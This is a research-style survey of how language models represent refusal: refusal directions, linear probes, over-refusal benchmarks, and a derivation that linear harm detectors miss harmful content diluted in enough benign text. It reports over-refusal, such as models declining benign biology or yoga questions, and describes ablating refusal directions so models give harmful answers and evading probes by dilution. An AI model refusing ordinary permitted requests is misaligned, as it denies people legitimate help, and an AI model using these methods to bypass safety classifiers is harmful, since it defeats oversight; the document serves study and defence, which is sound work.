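# Mixed benign and harmful inputs and the geometry of refusal in language models

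## Background: refusal, activations and four kinds of mixed input

A chat model refuses a request when it declines to carry it out. Harmful and harmless requests produce internal states that lie on opposite sides of a roughly flat boundary, which separates them almost perfectly on standard test sets. What happens to an input that is partly harmful and partly harmless?

### How a model learns to refuse

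A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that point it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with ideal replies, which are refusals when the prompt is harmful, and adjust the model's weights to make those replies likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional aim of refusal training as a binary decision in which the model complies fully if the prompt is safe and refuses if it is not.

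Models can learn to refuse from relatively few examples of refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, so refusals made up about 5% of the examples. The two larger models then withstood more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest withstood about 75%. The ordinary examples matter as much as the refusals. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trained six models on refusals alone, and they refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts but also 19% to 99% of harmless ones.

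That last figure is an extreme case of over-refusal, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, define as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Ordinary training produces milder forms. The models that Lu and colleagues trained on the mixed data also refused more than 20% of prompts that merely sounded harmful. They argue that a training step on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on another roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts' gradients (the weight changes that training on each prompt would produce). Harmful and harmful-sounding prompts stayed highly similar by this measure throughout training, so learning to refuse the harmful ones also made the models refuse the harmful-sounding ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, had earlier attributed over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain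 words. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended strongly to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, refused benign biology prompts in 91.7% of trials. Developers differ widely in where they set the boundary for refusal. Mistral Large 3 refused in under 1% of trials on the whole prompt set, which includes borderline prompts.

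Some developers have also moved away from a strict boundary on the prompt. OpenAI trained GPT-5 using a method Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions, which rewards a reply by its helpfulness multiplied by its safety. An unsafe reply gets no reward, but a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still score well, so the model has an alternative to refusing or fully complying with a mixed request. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method as well as the data changes how a model computes refusal. Most of the evidence on the geometry of refusal comes from open models with fewer than a hundred billion parameters, because outsiders can inspect their internal states. The findings may not carry over in detail to the largest commercial systems.

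### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard description, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out, each layer adds two things to a token's vector:

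vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the step that moves information between positions, because it computes its contribution from the token's own vector and those of all earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) works on one position at a time. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream. An activation here means the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much-studied open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers.

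Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at an early token does not depend on what comes later in the prompt, while the activation at the last token can depend on the whole prompt. If a harmful sentence follows ten harmless paragraphs, the activations in those paragraphs are the same as they would have been without it.

Chat software wraps the user's request in a fixed template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The markers after the request are the same for every prompt, so any differences in their activations must come from their position or from the text before them. This makes them a convenient place to compare prompts. Arditi and colleagues measured activations at these markers, just before the answer starts, and used them to derive the refusal direction, which is usually the average activation on harmful prompts minus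 the average on harmless ones.

The token position at which activations are read matters. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, including the template. At the end of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the end of the prompt, by whether the model went on to refuse. A harmless request that the model wrongly refused therefore clustered with the harmless requests at the first position and with the refused ones at the second. Zhao and colleagues examined these positions because models often stopped refusing when the template's closing markers were removed, which suggests that the decision to refuse forms at least partly on those tokens.

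### Probes, thresholds and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a direction w and scores an activation h by the dot product w · h, which measures how far h extends along w. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the probe flags the input as harmful. The points where w · h equals τ form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a flat sheet. This is the flat boundary in the opening question. Changing τ shifts the hyperplane without tilting it.

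Each token in a prompt has its own activations, so a probe needs a pooling rule to produce one score for the whole prompt. The rule may use only the last token, average over all tokens, or take the largest value.

At a given threshold, a probe's true-positive rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful input above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

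A good ranking does not guarantee a good threshold. Take an invented probe that gives scores from 1 to 4 to 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests:

| Score | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | False-positive rate if the probe flags this score and above | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 0 | 70 | 10% | 100% |
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

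Suppose a detector scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Thirty harmful requests outscore every harmless one, and the other seventy outscore all but the same ten harmless ones, which gives a high AUROC of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless requests must set the threshold above the scores of those seventy, and so misses 70% of the harmful requests. A threshold low enough to catch every harmful request also blocks 10% of the harmless ones. The number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught then depends on the traffic. If there are 10,000 harmless requests for every 10 harmful ones, the detector blocks 1,000 harmless requests to stop those 10.

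Real detectors can also have a high AUROC but miss many harmful prompts at a low false-positive rate. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted linear probes to twelve small models. The probe based on a plain difference of averages reached a mean AUROC of 0.975 but caught only 70.6% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. A deployed nine-billion-parameter safety classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 30% at the same rate.

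Thresholds can also fail because the inputs change. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) set each probe's threshold so that about 95% of a calibration set of harmful requests exceeded it. The probes' AUROC on broad test data was at least 0.996. Schwarz then applied the same thresholds to 70 harmless requests on subjects that also come up in harmful ones, and the probe for one of the five models flagged 69 of them, because these requests lay closer to the harmful ones than the harmless inputs it was trained on did.

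### Four kinds of mixed input

"Mixed" covers several situations, and they strain a flat boundary in different ways.

The simplest kind of mixed input is a small harmful part in a large amount of benign text, such as one abusive sentence in a long forum thread about tomatoes. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, built such inputs by shuffling labelled sentences together, with the harmful share between 5% and 50% and the total length between 600 and 6,000 tokens. The worry is that a growing share of benign text may dilute the signal from the harmful part until the whole input no longer crosses the threshold for refusal.

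Other inputs place harmful content inside a benign task, as when a user asks for a translation of a threatening letter. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) distinguish judging the task, which is harmless here, from judging the content, which is not. They hold that a model should stop, as a professional translator would. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) class refusing to translate or analyse sensitive text as an error because the task is legitimate. The disagreement is partly due to the material, since Chu and colleagues supplied passages of harmful knowledge whereas Maskey and colleagues mostly used short questions and instructions. Even so, two studies can give opposite labels to inputs of the same form, so a failure rate for this kind of input is hard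 to interpret without knowing which rule the researchers applied.

Harmful and legitimate requests may also share a subject. For example, one person may ask how to repair the lock on their own front door, and another how to get past a neighbour's. The two requests use nearly the same vocabulary, so the harmful one is mixed in the sense that most of its wording could appear in a harmless request. Researchers study this with matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on one subject in similar wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses benign, malicious and ambiguous versions of each task to test whether a model adjusts how much help it gives. Schwarz treats the correct label as depending on the wording, the person's intent and the circumstances, such as whether they have authorisation, but a probe can use only what the wording reveals.

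The last kind is compositional harm, in which the parts are harmless separately but harmful together. A note that a guest has a severe nut allergy is harmless, and so is a recipe for almond cake, but a request to serve that cake to that guest is dangerous. Of the four possible pairings (allergy or none, almonds or none), only one is harmful. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) study compositional harm in image-text pairs. They compare the harmful pairing with partly benign ones to isolate the effect of the combination.

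A remedy for one of these problems can be useless for another or make it worse. Scoring every token separately helps with dilution, because the benign text can no longer mask the harmful sentence. But it could also increase false alarms on requests like the one from the homeowner with the broken lock, which contains alarming words but is harmless. For requests that share a subject, it is more promising to train the probe on matched pairs, so that it has to rely on something other than the topic. Harm inside a benign task first requires a policy decision, such as whether a model should translate harmful text, and a detector cannot make that decision. Compositional harm can't be found by checking the parts one by one. A probe can detect it only if the model has combined the parts by the time the probe reads its activations, which attention makes possible at later tokens but does not guarantee.

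### The datasets that recur

This research often uses four collections of prompts. AdvBench has 520 direct harmful instructions. Alpaca is a large set of ordinary instructions for an assistant, and it usually serves as the harmless set in comparisons. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench similarly has 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and it adds 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything.

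Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models and found that the classic over-refusal sets, including XSTest, were close to saturated. A low refusal rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a current model handles borderline requests well.

AdvBench and Alpaca have a different weakness, which affects how to interpret the near-perfect separation that researchers report between them. The two sets differ in subject, tone and even punctuation. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench prompts all end with a full stop while Alpaca instructions typically do not, so a classifier could separate them almost perfectly from the final character alone. Llorente-Saguer and Schwarz both strip the closing punctuation before they measure anything, but the differences in subject and tone remain,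 and a probe can use those just as well.

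## The refusal direction and the evidence for more than one

Comparing a model's activations on harmful and ordinary prompts yields a direction as well as a classifier. Researchers can add that direction to the activations, or remove it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The approach goes back to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which used contrasting prompts to extract directions for concepts such as honesty and fairness. Arditi and colleagues applied it to refusal in 2024, and most later work either builds on their result or disputes how much it explains.

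### Finding the direction and testing it

The method, difference-in-means, starts from a set of harmful prompts, a set of harmless ones, and a choice of layer and token position. The researcher records one activation per prompt, averages the harmful ones to get μ_harmful and the harmless ones to get μ_harmless, and subtracts:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which points in the same direction and has length 1.

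Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful prompts from AdvBench and three similar collections, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They computed r at every layer and at every template marker after the request, so a model with 32 layers and five markers would yield 160 candidates. They tested each candidate on 32 more prompts of each kind and kept the one with the most effect on refusal and the least on other behaviour.

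The two tests are simple operations on an activation x:

adding the direction: x′ = x + r

projecting it out: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Adding r to a harmless activation shifts it towards the harmful average. If r matters for refusal, the model should start refusing harmless requests. Projecting out r, also called ablation, subtracts the component of an activation x that lies along r̂. If refusal depends on this component, the model should stop refusing.

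Suppose activations have only two numbers, and that harmful prompts average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). Then r is (4, 0). Adding r to a harmless activation at (1, 3) gives (5, 3), and projecting r out of (5, 3) gives (0, 3). Ablation therefore sets the component along r to 0 rather than to the harmless average of 1, and it can produce activations that no ordinary prompt would.

### What the 2024 experiments showed

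Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and hardly any of 100 harmless ones. With the direction projected out, they refused fewer of the harmful requests and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

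They concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Both claims are narrower than they sound, because they are only about interventions. "Necessary" means that removing the direction reduces refusal, and "sufficient" means that adding it produces a refusal.

Neither test shows that the direction is unique. The researchers chose it from many candidates because it had the effects they were looking for, and other directions could have the same effects. The direction was also not always necessary for refusal. With it removed and no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 harmful requests. With its default system prompt, the figure was only 22.6%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something other than the removed component was still preventing harmful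 answers in those models. Qwen models behaved much the same with and without a system prompt.

Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the two sets of prompts differ in both harmfulness and refusal. The difference between their average activations could therefore reflect harmfulness, refusal, or a mixture of the two.

### Registering harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues separated the two by computing a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, where activations cluster by harmfulness, and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt, where they cluster by refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

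Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that test alone could not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing require opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

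In the reverse case, the request was harmful and the model answered "Certainly". In Zhao and colleagues' example, either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The refusal direction therefore pushed towards "No" whatever the request was. But "No" is a cooperative answer to the question here, and a model that declined would not answer at all. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline, because it could simply favour words common in refusals.

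The separation means that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. At the last token of the request, the model's representations of harmful requests it answered were closer to those of harmful requests it refused than to those of harmless requests. With some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal), the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Further training models to accept harmful requests also barely changed the harmfulness signal.

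Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. On harmful requests that used persuasion techniques, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. A model may therefore fail to refuse a request even when its activations contain the information that the request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions so that the model more reliably refuses requests it represents as harmful.

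### A cone, a subspace or a curved cluster

Later work also questioned whether refusal has only one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, instead of averaging activations, to find refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They looked for vectors that would make refusal more likely when increased, and would end refusal but leave harmless answers alone when removed.

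Their directions had fewer side effects than the difference in means. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without intervention, 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction removed, and 56.7 with theirs removed. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average with their directions. The difference in means evidently includes components unrelated to refusal, which is expected because the two prompt sets also differ in subject and tone.

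They then looked for whole regions of directions that work, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from several vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to each other and contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is above zero. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. Negative weights are ruled out because they would reverse a vector's effect, so that it worked against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of more than one dimension in which every direction they contain controls refusal.

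A cone of refusal directions is compatible with a single flat boundary. For example, a model might refuse whenever the sum of two numbers in its activation exceeds a threshold. The boundary is then a straight line, but adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or any mixture of the two pushes the activation towards refusal, because each increases the sum.

Two directions can be at right angles and still interact. Later layers transform the activations, so removing one direction early on can change how far later activations extend along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if intervening on either one leaves the other unaffected. Several refusal directions met this criterion, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are.

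A different method gave similar but less clear-cut results. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) used a kernel method to fit a nonlinear function that predicts whether a prompt was harmful from how similar its activation is to those of the training examples. Winninger then found the directions in which the prediction changes fastest, on average across the data, and ranked them. The training data were matched pairs in several languages, so differences in subject should matter less than with AdvBench and Alpaca.

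The test was how often models gave harmful answers after the removal of one, three or five directions. Qwen2.5 7B, which does not reason before answering, did so in 77% of cases after the removal of one. In the Qwen3 family of reasoning models, the result depended on size:

| Model | Unmodified | One direction removed | Three removed | Five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
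| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing up to ten random directions did not reduce refusal in the two largest models, so general damage does not explain the increase. Of the directions the method found, only the first reliably caused refusals when Winninger added it to harmless requests. The second did so for some requests before the output turned into nonsense, and the rest had no clear effect. Removing the other directions was also much less effective when the first was left in place. For the largest model, even five directions account for only a small part of refusal. Refusal in that model may depend on many more directions, or the method may not find the right ones. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Arditi and colleagues found a single direction effective in non-reasoning models of up to 72 billion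 parameters.

In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that refusal is nonlinear. They recorded activations from six models with at most about three billion parameters and compressed the activations using three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions along which the data vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed to keep nearby points close together. They scored the separation between harmful and harmless prompts on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. PCA scored between −0.40 and −0.51, t-SNE between −0.60 and −0.73, and UMAP between −0.65 and −0.89.

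These scores do not show that a linear boundary fails. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, regardless of the labels, and these may not be the ones that separate harmful from harmless prompts. A hyperplane in the full space could separate the two sets perfectly even if they overlap in the PCA plot. The nonlinear projections, by contrast, tend to exaggerate clusters. The prompts were again AdvBench-style instructions and Alpaca. In Qwen2 0.5B, the PCA separation was strongest in the first layer, which suggests that it reflects surface wording more than a decision to refuse. A fair test would compare a linear and a nonlinear classifier on new prompts.

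### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question lacks necessary information or asks for something the model cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one group, and refusals due to missing information or abilities formed another.

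When Joad and colleagues added these directions, however, the differences mostly disappeared. Their test set had 100 prompts the model should refuse and 100 it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model was right on exactly half of each kind. With any of the eleven directions added, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. They describe this as a single control knob. These final rates are similar partly because the researchers set the strength of each direction high enough to produce near-universal refusal, but both rates also rose together at lower strengths. There was at least one exception in Qwen, where the direction from incomplete requests left both rates close to 50%.

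The wording did differ. Directions from safety refusals produced responses about harm and illegality, while directions from questions that treat the model as a person produced responses stressing that the model is not human. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect in Gemma 2 9B using requests for its system prompt, which the model already refused. Adding a harmful-minus-harmless direction raised the number of safety-related expressions from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. The reverse intervention, which applied a direction derived from system-prompt requests to harmful prompts, had a much weaker effect on wording. The experiment used only ten prompts per condition, but safety-related expressions increased for all ten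 system-prompt requests at the highest strength of the harmful-minus-harmless direction.

Removing directions showed differences between them that adding them had not. When Joad and colleagues projected out the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. In another comparison, on prompts that Gemma had refused, removing the direction for any single category ended at most 14.1% of the refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories ended 81.1%. Removing the safety direction ended only 1.8% of these refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in the first comparison. Still, the mixed direction's success suggests that a single direction can work well because it averages over several components.

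An analysis with sparse autoencoders supports this reading. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few components from a large learned dictionary. Joad and colleagues found a small core of components shared by all eleven kinds of refusal, and many others specific to one or a few kinds. Adding almost any refusal direction would activate the core, which would explain the common effect on whether the model refuses. The other components would then shape the wording.

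### Over-refusal has a different geometry

Maskey and colleagues tested whether over-refusal occurs simply because harmless requests land too far along the refusal direction, in which case reducing that direction a little would be a natural cure. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, using requests to analyse, translate or otherwise process a piece of text. They compared two directions, both starting from the average of harmless requests that the model answered. One leads to the average of refused harmful requests, and the other to the average of refused harmless requests.

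Projecting out the first direction cut refusals of harmful requests by 45 percentage points, from 65% to 20%, and over-refusal by 30 points, from 55% to 25%. (Another table in the same paper gives the starting rate for harmful requests as 68%.) Adjustments specific to each task eliminated over-refusal but still cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 30%.

To explain this, Maskey and colleagues looked at how the activations cluster. In the middle layers, requests grouped mainly by task, with translations in one cluster and sentiment analyses in another. Wrongly refused requests were inside their task's cluster, a short distance from the ones the model answered. They then computed a refusal direction for each task, with one set of directions for harmful requests and another for over-refusal. The best single direction captured 79.7% of the harmful set and 46.9% of the over-refusal set.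 Over-refusal also needed more dimensions to describe most of its variation.

The contrast was much smaller in the other two models:

| Model | Share of harmful-refusal directions that one direction captures | Share of over-refusal directions that one direction captures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In Gemma 3, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were also almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.67 in Llama. One direction summarises refusals of harmful requests fairly well in all three models. Over-refusal has so far been found to have a clearly different shape only in Llama, and that finding also depends on the disputed decision to count refusals of sensitive text in a legitimate task as errors.

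### How training shapes the direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that refusals of very different requests share a direction because the refusals in the training data have repetitive openings. When a model learns to begin a reply with a particular word, training pushes the final activation towards the vector that represents that word. If nearly every refusal begins with the same word, training pushes the final activation for nearly every harmful prompt in a similar direction.

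Labunets measured the spread with the stable rank, which divides the total squared size of a set of vectors by the squared size along their strongest direction. It is 1 if all the vectors lie on a single line and grows as they spread out. For the opening words themselves, the stable rank has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common word)

The stable rank of the training targets is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. The network does not have to preserve this rank. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, Labunets found that the harmful prompts' activations had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 when measured from the harmless average.

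Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions and varied only the refusals, which began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different words. Labunets then compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then reduced refusal less. These results suggest that the single direction is partly a product of formulaic training data, and they fit the suspicion that this direction favours the words of a refusal. They come from one model with a billion parameters, so they may not carry over to much larger ones.

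When the direction appears in training also fits this account. OLMo 2's checkpoints from successive training stages show that the model rarely refused before supervised fine-tuning, and removing its difference-in-means direction changed almost nothing. After supervised fine-tuning, the direction affected refusal, and it stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through later training.

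Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and they can decide whether to refuse while they reason. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), studied four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed with each other much more than answers that shared only the prompt. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined the outcome.

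Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted refusal directions, either from the end of the prompt or from the chain of thought. Removing them increased harmful answers in all four models, but less reliably than in models without reasoning. It also typically lowered performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. In these models, a measurement taken before the reasoning starts can miss part of the decision to refuse. This matters for current systems because most of the evidence for a single direction comes from older models that answer immediately.

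### Controlling refusal and classifying inputs

The interventions show that pushing activations along certain directions changes whether a model refuses, but not that a flat boundary separates the activations of ordinary harmful and harmless inputs. Maskey and colleagues make a related distinction between causal linearity, where removing one direction changes behaviour, and representational linearity, where one direction summarises a set of activations well. The separability of two classes of inputs is a further property that has to be tested separately.

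In steering experiments by Joad and colleagues, the directions pushed Gemma from refusing half the prompts to refusing nearly all of them, but its accuracy stayed between 49% and 51.5%. Adding the same vector to every activation moves harmful and harmless requests together, so a direction can control refusal perfectly and still carry no information about which requests should be refused.

A direction can also separate two sets of prompts without causing refusal. Khindkar and Povarova had ten prompts per category and activations of 3,584 numbers, and they point out that any linear classifier can perfectly separate so few points in so many dimensions. Similarly, a direction that tracked the full stops in AdvBench would separate it from Alpaca, but there is no reason to expect that adding that direction would make a model refuse.

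An invented model with two-number activations shows how a direction can pass both intervention tests even though no flat boundary exists. The model refuses if either number is greater than 1:

| Activation | Original behaviour | After adding (2, 2) | After projecting out (1, 1) | Score along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | refuses | (4, 2), refuses | (1, −1), complies | 2 |
| (0, 2) | refuses | (2, 4), refuses | (−1, 1), complies | 2 |
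| (1, 1) | complies | (3, 3), refuses | (0, 0), complies | 2 |
| (0, 0) | complies | (2, 2), refuses | (0, 0), complies | 0 |

Difference-in-means finds the direction (1, 1) here, because the refused activations average (1, 1) and the others average (0.5, 0.5). Adding enough of this direction always causes refusal, and removing it always prevents refusal, so it is necessary and sufficient by the standard of the 2024 experiments. Yet the activation (1, 1), which the model answers, has the same score along this direction as the two activations the model refuses. No straight line can separate (1, 1) from those two, because it is their midpoint, and a line with both of them on one side has their midpoint on that side as well.

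Interventions alone cannot show whether real models resemble this one. That requires testing how well a linear classifier sorts new inputs, including mixed ones, for which a flat boundary implies specific results.

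## What a linear boundary implies for a mixed input

If a model refuses whenever a linear score of one activation exceeds a threshold, and mixing two texts averages their activations, then adding enough benign text to a harmful request will always prevent a refusal. The derivation is original to this report and needs only simple algebra and standard facts about convex sets, but the result applies to an idealised detector.

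The derivation applies directly to a probe, but it applies to a model's own refusals only to the extent that the model relies on such a score. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared three chat models with their base models, which had no safety training. Linear probes separated the same harmful and benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models and 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models. Most of the separation therefore exists before a model learns to refuse.

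### The share at which a detector misses the harm

Write the score as s(h) = w · h + b, where w is the probe's direction and b is minus its threshold, so that the probe flags an activation h when s(h) is above zero. A benign activation h_B has a negative score s_B, and a harmful activation h_H has a positive score s_H. Now take a mixed input whose activation is an average of the two, with a harmful share λ between 0 and 1:

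h_mix = (1 − λ) h_B + λ h_H

The two shares sum to 1, so the constant b passes through the average unchanged, and the scores average in the same way as the activations:

s(h_mix) = (1 − λ) s_B + λ s_H

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the score moves in a straight line from s_B to s_H. It crosses zero at

λ* = |s_B| / (|s_B| + s_H)

and the detector misses the harm whenever λ is below this critical share.

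If the harmful score is 3 and the benign score is −1, the critical share is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. If the operator raises the threshold by 2, the scores become 1 and −3, and the critical share rises to 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

| Harmful share λ | Score with the low threshold | Score with the high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 0.1 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
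| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Both settings sort the two pure inputs correctly and have the same AUROC, so a test on pure inputs would not reveal how differently they treat mixtures. If the harmful share of each activation exactly matched the harmful share of the text, the low threshold would catch only the long inputs from Ghorbanpour and Fraser that were more than a quarter harmful. The high threshold would catch none, since at most half of the text was harmful.

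*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) controls refusal using a scale that measures how far an activation extends along the refusal direction, with 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average. A mixture of those two averages with harmful share λ lies at λ on this scale, so the critical share is the position of the threshold. A threshold halfway between the averages therefore misses any mixture of them that is less than half harmful.

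An operator could lower the threshold to catch smaller harmful shares, but this would also flag more harmless prompts, because their scores vary around 0. Suppose harmless and harmful prompts each follow a bell curve around their average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The detector then separates pure prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of practically 1. To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold must be about 0.23. Mixtures with a 10% harmful share would centre on 0.1, and if they varied as much as the harmless prompts, the detector would miss about 91% of them.

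### Why more flat boundaries do not remove the problem

One response is to use many probes, each for a different kind of harm, and to treat an input as safe only if every probe classifies it as safe. This can lower the critical share, but some mixtures will still go undetected.

This follows from convexity. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* lists half-spaces (everything on one side of a hyperplane), balls and ellipsoids as examples, and notes that the intersection of any number of convex sets is also convex. The safe region of one linear probe is a half-space. If fifty probes must all agree that an input is safe, their safe region is the intersection of fifty half-spaces, which is also convex.

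Any average of two points in a convex safe region is also in the region. If a detector with such a region clears two activations separately, it must also clear any average of them, however many probes it has. This includes any average of activations from the harmless parts of a harmful combination.

Because the safe region is convex, a mixture that moves from a benign activation towards a harmful one leaves the region once and does not re-enter it. With several probes, the detector's critical share is the lowest critical share among the probes that flag the harmful activation. If one of these probes has a critical share of 0.75 and another 0.25, the detector catches mixtures with a harmful share above 0.25. Further probes may lower this threshold, but they cannot lower it to zero if the benign activation is strictly inside the safe region. The same limit applies to a curved boundary, because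 any detector that clears small variations around a benign activation also clears mixtures close enough to it.

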